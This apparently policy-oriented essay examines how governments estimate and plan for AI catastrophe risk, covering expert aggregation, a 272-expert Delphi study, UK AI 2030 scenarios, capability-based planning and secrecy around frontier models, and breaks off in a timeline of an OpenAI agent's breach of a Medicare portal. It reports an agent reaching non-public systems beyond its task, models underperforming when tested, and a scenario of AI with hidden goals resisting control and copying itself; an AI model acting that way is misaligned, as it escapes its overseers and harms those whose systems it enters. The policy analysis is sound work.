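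Organisers often weight every expert equally, although some know more than others. Letting experts rate themselves does not solve this. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) warns that overconfident people would get too much weight, and cites evidence that women have rated their own expertise lower than men. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) explains that an expert's weight depends on calibration, a measure of accuracy, and on how much uncertainty the expert's answers leave.

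Suppose two experts answer ten test questions, each time giving a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. The first expert's ranges contain it nine times, about as often as they should, and the second expert's only four times. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts, so Cooke's method would give the second expert's answers almost no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could get nine out of ten by giving very wide ones.

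This harsh scoring often gives all the weight to a few experts, and in many cases to just one, according to *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023). The estimate from a panel that officials chose for its variety can therefore reflect only one person's opinion.

Suitable test questions about unprecedented events are also hard to find. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a 2019 elicitation on motor neurone disease in which researchers were able to put ten test questions to three medical specialists. An organiser could ask AI specialists how fast AI systems improved last year, but nobody knows whether people who answer that well are also good at judging the chance of a disaster. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026)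 found that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration properly.

### Five estimates, three answers

Someone then has to combine the experts' estimates into one figure, either by getting the group to agree or by applying a formula. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 5.2% and the median is 1%. Another common formula uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.66%. The highest of these three results is about eight times the lowest, although all three come from the same five estimates.

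The most worried expert contributes 4 of the 5.2 percentage points in the mean. If that expert said 40% instead of 20%, the mean would rise to 9.2%, the median would stay at 1%, and the odds method would give 0.81%. The odds method is more sensitive than the mean to very low estimates. If the least worried expert said one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the odds method would give 0.07%, while the mean would hardly change.

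The mean makes sense if an official thinks that one of the five experts is right but cannot tell which. As in the formula for model error, a one-in-five chance that the risk is 20% makes the overall risk at least 4%. The odds method makes more sense if each expert has part of the evidence and the truth probably lies between their estimates. The median limits the effect of one eccentric estimate at either end, but it doesn't reflect how high the most worried experts' estimates are. None of these methods is always correct, so a government that publishes only the combined figure hides an important choice of method.

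### A survey of 272 AI specialists

The choice affects the largest recent exercise of this kind, a three-round Delphi study of 272 specialists from 37 countries, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Between September and November 2025, the experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or a comparable intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy.

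In one of the two futures the experts considered, governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. For that future, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave a 21.5% chance to dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or copy itself, and 21% to weapons and cyberattacks.

In the other future, governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks still exceeded 10%. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power). All 24 remained at 5% or more. The researchers did not say which measures they meant, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

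Because these figures are means and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, a worried minority could have raised the estimates for some risks above 10%. The researchers have published their data, so anyone can recalculate the estimates with the other formulas.

People who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. The researchers could track replies to 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those people (about 20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds, and 79% of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe. Only 34 experts listed environmental harm among their fields, while 163 listed the lack of transparency in AI systems. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general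 forecasters do, and that people may be especially concerned about the risks they study.

Adding the figures up does not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, since 18 risks at 10% each would come to 180%. If the risks were independent, the chance would be 85%. They are not independent, because an AI-designed pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers could make several risks worse at once. The researchers warned against combining the figures, according to a press release from GlobeNewswire (2026), and they never asked the experts how likely at least one catastrophe was.

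### What the $100 billion criterion does

A financial loss alone could count as "catastrophic" in the study, though the word suggests mass death. US government agencies have commonly valued preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a million deaths equal a loss of over $10 trillion, at least a hundred times the study's financial criterion. Saeri and colleagues accept that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on money because it is easier to quantify.

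The researchers first set the criterion for catastrophic damage at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even the higher criterion could be met without any disaster if experts added up the losses over five years. One expert wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of discrimination by AI systems below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion in five years. The change also left a gap in the scale. The level below catastrophic stopped at $10 billion, so no level covered a loss of $50 billion.

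Some of the results make more sense as predictions of financial or social harm. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, but probably few of them expected it to kill a million people by 2030. Even the estimate for exposure to toxic content stayed at 5% or more with mitigation, though one expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may also put a few in every box out of caution. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is ambiguous because it covers both biological weapons, which could kill millions, and cybercrime, which is more likely to cost billions.

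The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting exercise, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least about 800 million people. Its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The participants and the question were both different, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the definition, but it suggests that the definition matters a great deal.

Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, said that a mature industry such as nuclear power or aviation would find risks this high intolerable. That may be true, but the Fukushima nuclear accident would have counted as catastrophic in this study, since the Japanese government expects it to cost well over $100 billion. The experts' figures are good evidence that many specialists expect AI to do very serious damage, but poor evidence of how likely it is to kill a million people. The researchers could find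 out by asking about deaths and financial losses separately.

### Forecasters who argued and still disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to see whether debate would bring people's estimates closer together. The participants were specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars a few months ahead. They made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and tried to persuade each other. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. At the end, the typical AI specialist put it at about 3%, and the typical superforecaster at about 0.4%.

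By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been settled, and the institute found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had, on average, put the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that, judging by recent test results, the median expert on a newer panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

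This is a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on AI advancing slowly, but it does not show that the specialists were right about extinction. Someone who is wrong about how soon AI will do advanced mathematics can still be right that it will not kill everyone. The superforecasters earned their good records on questions that resolve within months and have plenty of precedents, and neither group has a record on events that happen once or never.

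Forecasts about AI have also been unstable. Sarma and colleagues describe two surveys, from 2022 and 2023, that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second. Asking the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

### Whether to give a number at all

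A guessed probability can look like a measurement. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, had told her in an interview that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. The Los Alamos report LA-602 contains no such calculation. When the physicist Adrian Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Hans Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high.

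There are also serious objections to publishing a single figure. Readers may remember the number and forget the reasons and doubts that came with it. They can easily repeat "a 10% chance of catastrophe" without the paragraph needed to define catastrophe. A minister who has seen the figure may judge every later estimate against it, even if the first one was poor.

Experts who give no probability for a disaster are still judging how likely it is. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability for a disaster at the LHC, but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". They must have thought the probability was very low, but a reader cannot tell how low or compare it with a limit. When Busza's group declined to say what risk was acceptable, Brookhaven still had to decide whether to run the collider. Officials who leave an AI disaster out of a national risk register have also judged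 how likely it is, and their judgement is harder to challenge because they have not written it down.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument using the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to calculate a probability from. NASA still had to choose whether to launch, and when a choice is unavoidable, decision makers have to work with rough and disputed estimates. Even Compton's invented figure was important because it showed people how much risk he had been willing to take on everyone's behalf.

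The case for giving numbers is stronger than the case against, if officials publish the individual estimates and the reasons for them along with the combined figure. They should also define the event and say how likely they think it is that the whole argument is wrong. A range from 0.01% to 20% is more honest than the word "unlikely", which could mean any of those figures, even though the range may look useless to a minister.

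Rough numbers can also be enough for a decision. Suppose the disaster in the example with five experts would cost £10 billion, and a defence that would certainly prevent it costs £50 million a year. The defence is worth buying if the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.5%. The mean, the median and the odds method all give a higher figure, so the choice of formula does not matter. If the defence cost £200 million a year, the chance would have to be above 2%, and only the mean is that high. Officials would then have to find out why one expert says 20% and another says 0.01%, or use an exercise that does not need a probability.

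## Using scenarios when probabilities are unknown

Officials can use a scenario exercise to test their plans against several futures without first settling whether the chance of a disaster is 20% or 0.01%. The choice of futures matters most, because a disaster that officials leave out gets no attention, however carefully they study the others.

### From 32 futures to five

In 2023 the British government built five AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains how. It is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. The office's companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, had presented the scenarios in October 2023.

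More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. The project team began with 27 things about AI that nobody could predict, such as how much computing power developers would have, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each, it described two extreme outcomes for 2030. The extremes for capability, for example, are AI that can set its own goals and act without human input, and AI that only responds to requests, with a person overseeing it.

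Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵, or 32, possible futures. To reduce the number, the team used morphological analysis, a method in which people list every combination, compare the outcomes in pairs, and strike out every future that contains a pair they judge implausible.

The table shows an invented example with only three uncertainties. Suppose the experts decide that people would not heavily use AI that is unsafe or weak.

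| Capability | Safety | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Safe | Heavy | Keep |
| High | Safe | Light | Keep |
| High | Unsafe | Heavy | Remove |
| High | Unsafe | Light | Keep |
| Low | Safe | Heavy | Remove |
| Low | Safe | Light | Keep |
| Low | Unsafe | Heavy | Remove |
| Low | Unsafe | Light | Keep |

Five of the eight futures remain. With all five uncertainties, the same two rules would cut 32 futures to 20, and a third rule about access and cooperation would cut them to 15. The real exercise ended with 13, so most of the cuts may have come from a few judgements about pairs. Experts then voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.

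### How a surprise can drop out

In the invented example, the rules exclude the future in which AI is powerful, unsafe and heavily used, which is probably the one a worried official would most want to study. The rule that excludes it is usually reasonable, since people tend to avoid products they do not trust. But companies in a race might use unsafe systems anyway, and a catastrophe may depend on that kind of exception.

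The 2023 set had no scenario like this, with low safety and high use. The Government Office for Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, and none with a safety score below 4 scored above 3 for use. The scores do not show whether the consistency test, the vote or another choice excluded such a scenario. The 2026 edition includes one that scores 1 for security and 4 for adoption.

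Voting can also favour familiar futures. Suppose 100 experts have five votes each. Sixty of them choose the same five moderate futures, and the other 40 each give one of their votes to the same strange future. Even with 40 votes, the strange future cannot finish higher than sixth. Voters who judge futures one at a time may also end up with five similar ones, because the most varied five of the 13 may not be the five most popular. The office says only that the vote helped to identify the final five, so its staff may have corrected for these problems.

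Some narrowing is necessary, because no department can test a plan against 32 futures. The office also knew that people tend to neglect unlikely events with severe consequences, and it advised departments to test their plans separately against "shocks", such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event nobody expected. Its example of an unexpected event, which it used again in 2026, is universal support for industry safety standards. That event would be welcome, so an official who followed the example might never consider a harmful one. A better safeguard would be to publish the rejected combinations with the reasons, and ask a separate group to explain how each could happen.

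### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June, replaced the first set of scenarios. The office worked with the AI Security Institute and the science department, and tested the new scenarios through expert workshops and peer review. The office separated the effect on jobs from the use of AI, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and rewrote all five scenarios. Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but four of the five new scenarios are successors to old ones.

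| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. For example, Slow Burn scores 3 for access in the main text but 2 in an annex. A capability score of 1 still means AI much more capable than today's.

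In 2023 the office deliberately left out mostly favourable scenarios because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action. In 2026 it added a fairly favourable one, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities. In this scenario, AI can do most of a remote employee's work, but people still supervise most tasks, unemployment stays stable and the economy booms.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. The leading system picked up hidden goals during training that lead it to resist control and seek influence. Its developers dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incidents look isolated and the repairs seem to work. Meanwhile, the AI gains control of critical systems. By 2040, in the most extreme case, it could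 threaten human existence.

The Government Office for Science wrote in 2023 that an existential threat would require AI systems to outpace safeguards, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. It said many experts thought this highly unlikely. Take-Off gives officials a concrete account of how such a threat might arise.

To make room for Augmented Growth, the office merged two older scenarios into Take-Off. In one of the older scenarios, anyone could obtain highly capable but unsafe AI. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems, and leading developers no longer release models for download. Models are widely available in Open Frontier, but they are much weaker. A department that uses only the 2026 set will therefore not test its plans against extremely capable, unsafe AI that anyone can download.

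### Who took part

The acknowledgements in the Government Office for Science's first report name 29 outside experts. Six worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and one worked at both Anthropic and New York University. The others included researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doctors, a law professor and several engineers. The government contributors included the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

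The 2026 list from the Government Office for Science is shorter, with 16 outside experts. Four of them were also on the first list, and only one of the 16, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, works for a leading AI developer. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops, but GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation are not listed among them. Neither list of experts names anyone from OpenAI.

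These lists show which professions and companies the office consulted, but not who objected to what. An expert who thought Take-Off was absurd would be listed the same way as one who thought it was too mild.

### Leaving out the likelihoods

The Government Office for Science declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that more data and calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. The experts it consulted in 2023 disagreed widely about when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, would arrive. Their estimates ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. Because the scenarios have no likelihoods, departments that disagree about the future can still work from the same ones.

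Departments that use scenarios still have to decide how much to spend. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only in the Take-Off scenario. A department that treats all five scenarios as equally likely gives Take-Off a 20% chance, so it values the safeguard at £4 billion and buys it. If the real chance is 2%, the safeguard is worth £400 million, less than it costs. If a department finds Take-Off too strange to discuss, it values the safeguard at nothing. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%, but the scenarios provide no way to estimate that chance.

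In practice, users make their own judgements about likelihood. The health department assumed high AI capability from the start and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This may have been sensible, but it meant deciding that slow progress was not worth planning for. The office also expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, although many companies and countries compete in Open Frontier, so it evidently does not consider all five futures equally likely in every respect.

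The office could leave official probabilities out of its scenarios and still ask each department to write down its own estimates. Rough ranges would be enough to show when one department had treated Take-Off as a serious possibility and another had ignored it.

### Leaving out British policy

The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new about AI. Officials can therefore test a policy by adding it to a scenario and seeing what changes. If the scenario already contained a new AI regulator, they could not tell how much good the regulator did.

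The scenarios assume that the government will do nothing before 2030, which the Government Office for Science acknowledged in 2023 was "implausible". Readers who mistake the scenarios for forecasts will probably find them too gloomy. The scenarios also cannot show what happens when departments' policies conflict, for example if one ministry encourages hospitals to depend on an AI system that another plans to restrict.

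The rule is hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries agree on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, so this scenario apparently depends on some British policy after all. A department that tests its plans against Augmented Growth should ask how those plans would fare if the negotiations failed.

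### Dark speculation

The British exercise produces stories without numbers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one group should write the stories and another should supply the numbers. They want to counter the "Lucretius problem", a name the writer Nassim Taleb gave to the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

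1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who does what and in what order.
2. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurance, estimates how likely the event is within a certain period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also follow real events and revise their estimates.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts on another one.

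The idea comes from an American programme for terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, containing 100 pounds of TNT and a specified amount of radioactive caesium. Although no such attack had ever happened, they had to estimate the property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers. The programme asked mainly about losses, so it is a better precedent for estimating the cost of a disaster than its probability.

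Carpenter and colleagues borrow a standard formula from insurance. If N(t) catastrophes happen in a period t, and the first costs Z₁, the second Z₂ and so on, the total loss is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

In the simplest version, the average loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by their average cost. Suppose a country has experienced only one kind of AI accident, which costs £1 billion and happens about once every ten years. Based on its records, the estimated average loss is £100 million a year. The storytellers then think of two more kinds of accident. The underwriters judge that one would cost £100 billion and happen once in 200 years, and that the other would cost £5 trillion and happen once in 10,000 years. Each adds £500 million a year, which raises the estimate to £1.1 billion a year, eleven times the estimate based on records alone.

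Carpenter and colleagues conclude from a more elaborate version of this model that the two groups should be independent. They expect the estimates to restrain pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters can give an implausible story a low probability. That is hard for people who have spent weeks making a disaster convincing. Each added detail makes a story less likely, even if it makes the story feel more real. A story with five steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, has only about a 3% chance of happening. Separation also helps the writers, who might otherwise drop a strange idea to avoid defending a probability for it.

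The procedure has not solved the problem of detail. The chance of a bomb on that corner in Atlanta at that hour is practically zero, but an official needs to know the chance of any similar attack. Somebody has to decide which details matter, and that decision could change the estimate enormously. For AI, the underwriters would have no more of a track record than the experts in other surveys. Publishing a story about a feasible attack could also create an information hazard.

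The model also assumes that nobody forgets a catastrophe once someone has imagined it, but British officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice and still planned for influenza.

### Preparing abilities that work in many crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows how much officials can work out about a scenario without knowing its probability. In its example, an AI system that its developer has not yet released copies itself to rented computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone would have the legal power to make the cloud company shut the system down. If nobody has that power, the government has found a gap in its defences, however likely the event is.

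In capability-based planning, a government prepares abilities that would be useful in many different crises. American defence planners already use this approach. The argument for it is that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as planners imagine. Britain, for example, had prepared for an influenza pandemic when COVID-19 arrived.

Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. They described each threat using three features, each with two possible values, such as whether the harm was intended. They then looked for a scenario for each of the eight combinations, including the odd ones, and took the most severe where several fitted. The British exercise, by contrast, discarded combinations that looked implausible.

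They then listed 65 abilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI model or the computers it runs on. For every scenario, a rater answers yes or no to whether the ability would apply, whether the government could use it in time and whether it is indispensable. The rater also scores its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Officials can then choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might favour abilities that help in many scenarios and do little harm, while another might consider only the worst cases.

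In a pilot, the researchers themselves rated 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities able to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing the deployment of an AI system in 32%.

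In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities were essential. If each of the 12 had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would be 54%. This is a strong reason to practise the whole response together.

Mengesha and colleagues do not claim that their ranking is reliable, and the pilot is far too small for that. "Mobilising institutions" may also score well partly because it is vague enough to help in almost any emergency. The method does not fully avoid probabilities either, because planners who count the scenarios in which an ability helps give a bizarre scenario the same weight as a likely one. A department does the same if it gives the five British futures equal weight.

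The approach still complements the British scenarios well, since they describe possible worlds but leave departments to work out what they would need to do in them. Officials could add AI scenarios to the UK's existing National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered 23 kinds of emergency response and included a red team for the first time. This would help turn newly identified risks into practical plans, which the OECD found to be difficult.

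### Deciding in advance when to act

A government cannot prepare every ability at once, but it can prepare the cheap and widely useful ones now and agree on triggers, observable events that would lead it to do more. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing multi-week software projects without human help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, plans based on slow progress would need revision.

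With a trigger, officials do not have to settle which forecast is right. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task that leading AI systems complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three months, but the same document elsewhere gives a doubling time of about seven months. If "several weeks" starts at 80 hours of work, AI would reach it in autumn 2026 at the faster rate and in autumn 2027 at the slower one. A government that has agreed what to do at 80 hours can wait until measurements show that AI has reached that level.

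But the measurement has to be good enough. The office warns that this measurement covers a narrow range of tasks, and a system that succeeds half the time is not reliable. Only AI companies can easily see how much of their research is done by AI, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the figure. People can also dispute whether a threshold has been crossed, especially when crossing it would be expensive. Governments should therefore decide beforehand who takes the measurement and what action the result will trigger.

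A trigger can also come too late. If it takes two years to pass a law and train a response team, a trigger that comes six months before a crisis is of little use. Slow preparations have to begin before the trigger, which should set off only what officials can do quickly. Sarma and colleagues also advise planners not to concentrate on comfortable futures, because preparations for a harder future often work in an easier one too.

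### The October 2026 measures

Britain's plans for incidents involving AI agents include some of this work. The Cabinet Office says the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are studying how the government should respond to such incidents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies it is used to. The government will also study how organisations could identify and report near misses, as the Blackett panel wanted.

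Ministers are also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human control. These plans are at an early stage, and the government still has to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the organisations that would carry them out. It has not decided which incidents companies would have to report. Without a clear definition of a near miss, a company could decide that an embarrassing one did not count.

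### Have scenarios changed any decisions?

The plans resemble what an official might propose after reading Take-Off, which the government had published four months earlier. But they also followed real incidents in which AI agents hacked into outside systems, and those incidents would probably have led to some response even without any scenarios.

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios to test policies and that there is regular demand for them. In its detailed example, the health department adapted three scenarios, interviewed doctors, regulators and others about them, and used the anonymous transcripts to improve them. This shows that officials took the exercise seriously. But the office does not name a policy that the department changed as a result, so the example does not show that the scenarios led to better decisions. A department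 could provide stronger evidence by recording its plan before a workshop and publishing what it changed afterwards.

The United States provides clearer evidence that scenarios can affect what a government prepares for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used 15 national planning scenarios to draw up a list of the abilities the country needed. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism, and according to Mengesha and colleagues, this skewed the list towards terrorism and away from other threats.

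## What governments and outside experts cannot see of frontier AI

An official who writes a scenario about AI has to judge how capable the best systems already are. Outsiders can only partly judge this for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because the developers hold the newest models, the results of their own tests and the records of what went wrong. Officials mostly rely on what the companies choose to publish.

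### What developers know first

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that much of this information stays inside the companies. Researchers have found that removing certain material from the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, so an assessor who knew what a company had left out could make a better guess at what its model can do.

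Outsiders cannot easily make up for their limited access to frontier models by building similar ones. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Officials know even less about internal deployment, which is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company before or without public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first and might never release some of them. A company that uses AI to speed up its own research can pull further ahead of its rivals, so it has a reason to keep its best research tool to itself.

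The models that AI companies use internally often have fewer restrictions than the ones they release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that companies use for research and that comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and start training new models. An outside expert who has thoroughly tested the public version may therefore know little about the risks of the internal one, even if the company built both from the same model.

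When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, academics test it and journalists write about it. A model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. As Kwon and Casper point out, this means regulators need information to oversee a system but can get it only through oversight. A regulator with the power to demand documents may not know which ones to ask for. American nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

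Outsiders find it especially hard to judge how much AI speeds up the companies' own research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. How much that speeds up research depends on how much of researchers' time went to programming. If AI made programming ten times faster and changed nothing else, research would go about 1.6 times as fast if programming used to take 40% of their time, and about 3.6 times as fast if it took 80%. The company can find out how its researchers spend their time, but officials cannot, so they would struggle to tell when AI had automated half of AI research, one of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggested.

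Developers do not fully understand their own models either. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that in some experiments models have done worse in tests than elsewhere. A company could therefore miss a dangerous ability, and a government with full access to its test results would then miss it too.

### Why companies and governments keep quiet

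Companies and governments have several motives for secrecy, and a response that suits one may be useless against another.

| Motive | What they withhold | A response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Training methods and plans for new models | Let officials see test results in confidence |
| Protection from theft | The model itself and how the company guards it | Describe what the model can do without handing it over |
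| Information hazards | Details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system | Publish how serious the danger is, without the details |
| Legal exposure | Incidents, or the use of unlicensed training data | Give some protection to companies that report promptly |
| Embarrassment | Failures that make a company or agency look careless | Require disclosure |
| State classification | Military, intelligence and diplomatic uses | Use reviewers with security clearance |

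Outsiders cannot easily tell why a company withholds information. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their training data private, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but Bengio and colleagues note that this secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted material. A company that fears a lawsuit is unlikely to say so if it can cite security instead. Officials can still ask for whatever the stated reason does not cover. For example, if a company says that the details of a test would help attackers, it can disclose when it ran the test and whether the result worried its staff.

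With state secrecy, by contrast, the government has the information and outside experts do not. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that states do not want to reveal where they use AI in diplomacy and security, and that their suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons to say little about failures. As a result, the most consequential uses are the hardest to see. The two researchers screened 79,954 records of published research and found only 12 relevant papers. Their search could not have found secret evaluations, so governments may be testing these systems more than the published research suggests. Officials who rank national risks may not see those tests either, if another department holds them.

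### Six months out of date

Independent researchers need time to get access to a model, test it and write up the results, and companies keep improving their models in the meantime. Suppose the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months. Over six months, it would then grow by one and a half doublings, or a factor of about 2.8. If researchers found that AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, the true figure six months later would be about 28 hours. An official relying on the old figure would wrongly conclude that AI could not carry out a cyber attack that takes an expert 20 hours.

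The four-month doubling time is an assumption, but it lies between the two in the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, which are about three months and about seven. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, which implies a doubling at least every seven and a half months or so. The table gives the factor by which old evidence would understate the length of tasks at each doubling time.

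| Doubling time | Evidence 6 months old | Evidence 12 months old |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 | 16 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.3 |

These rates come mostly from software tasks. Progress may be slower in other kinds of work, and it could slow down in software too. A system that can do tasks 2.8 times as long is also not necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous. But independent researchers can usually measure only the models they can access. If unreleased models are three months ahead of those, evidence that is six months old is nine months behind, and at a four-month doubling time the newest models could do tasks 4.8 times as long as the models tested.

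Publication adds to the delay. An official who relied in October on the International AI Safety Report from February was using evidence at least eight months old. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have quadrupled in that time.

Restricted releases, in which a developer gives a model only to selected users or blocks some of its abilities for everyone else, can also make public evidence misleading. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a model is good at breaking into computers, its developer might release it first to security firms so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

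Giving only selected users a version of the model without safeguards is a sensible precaution, but academics who test the public version are then measuring the safeguards as well as the model. They could easily underrate what it can do without them. The selected users would know more, but they may have agreed not to publish what they find. Officials who read a test result need to know which version the testers had.

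### Who knew about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

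The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The table draws mainly on the timeline that Information Age compiled from them in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also uses Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* for when the agency that runs Medicare notified the country's cyber security centre. Dates are in Australian time, which is why some accounts put the breach on 18 June.

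| Date | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old tests | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | Still only OpenAI |
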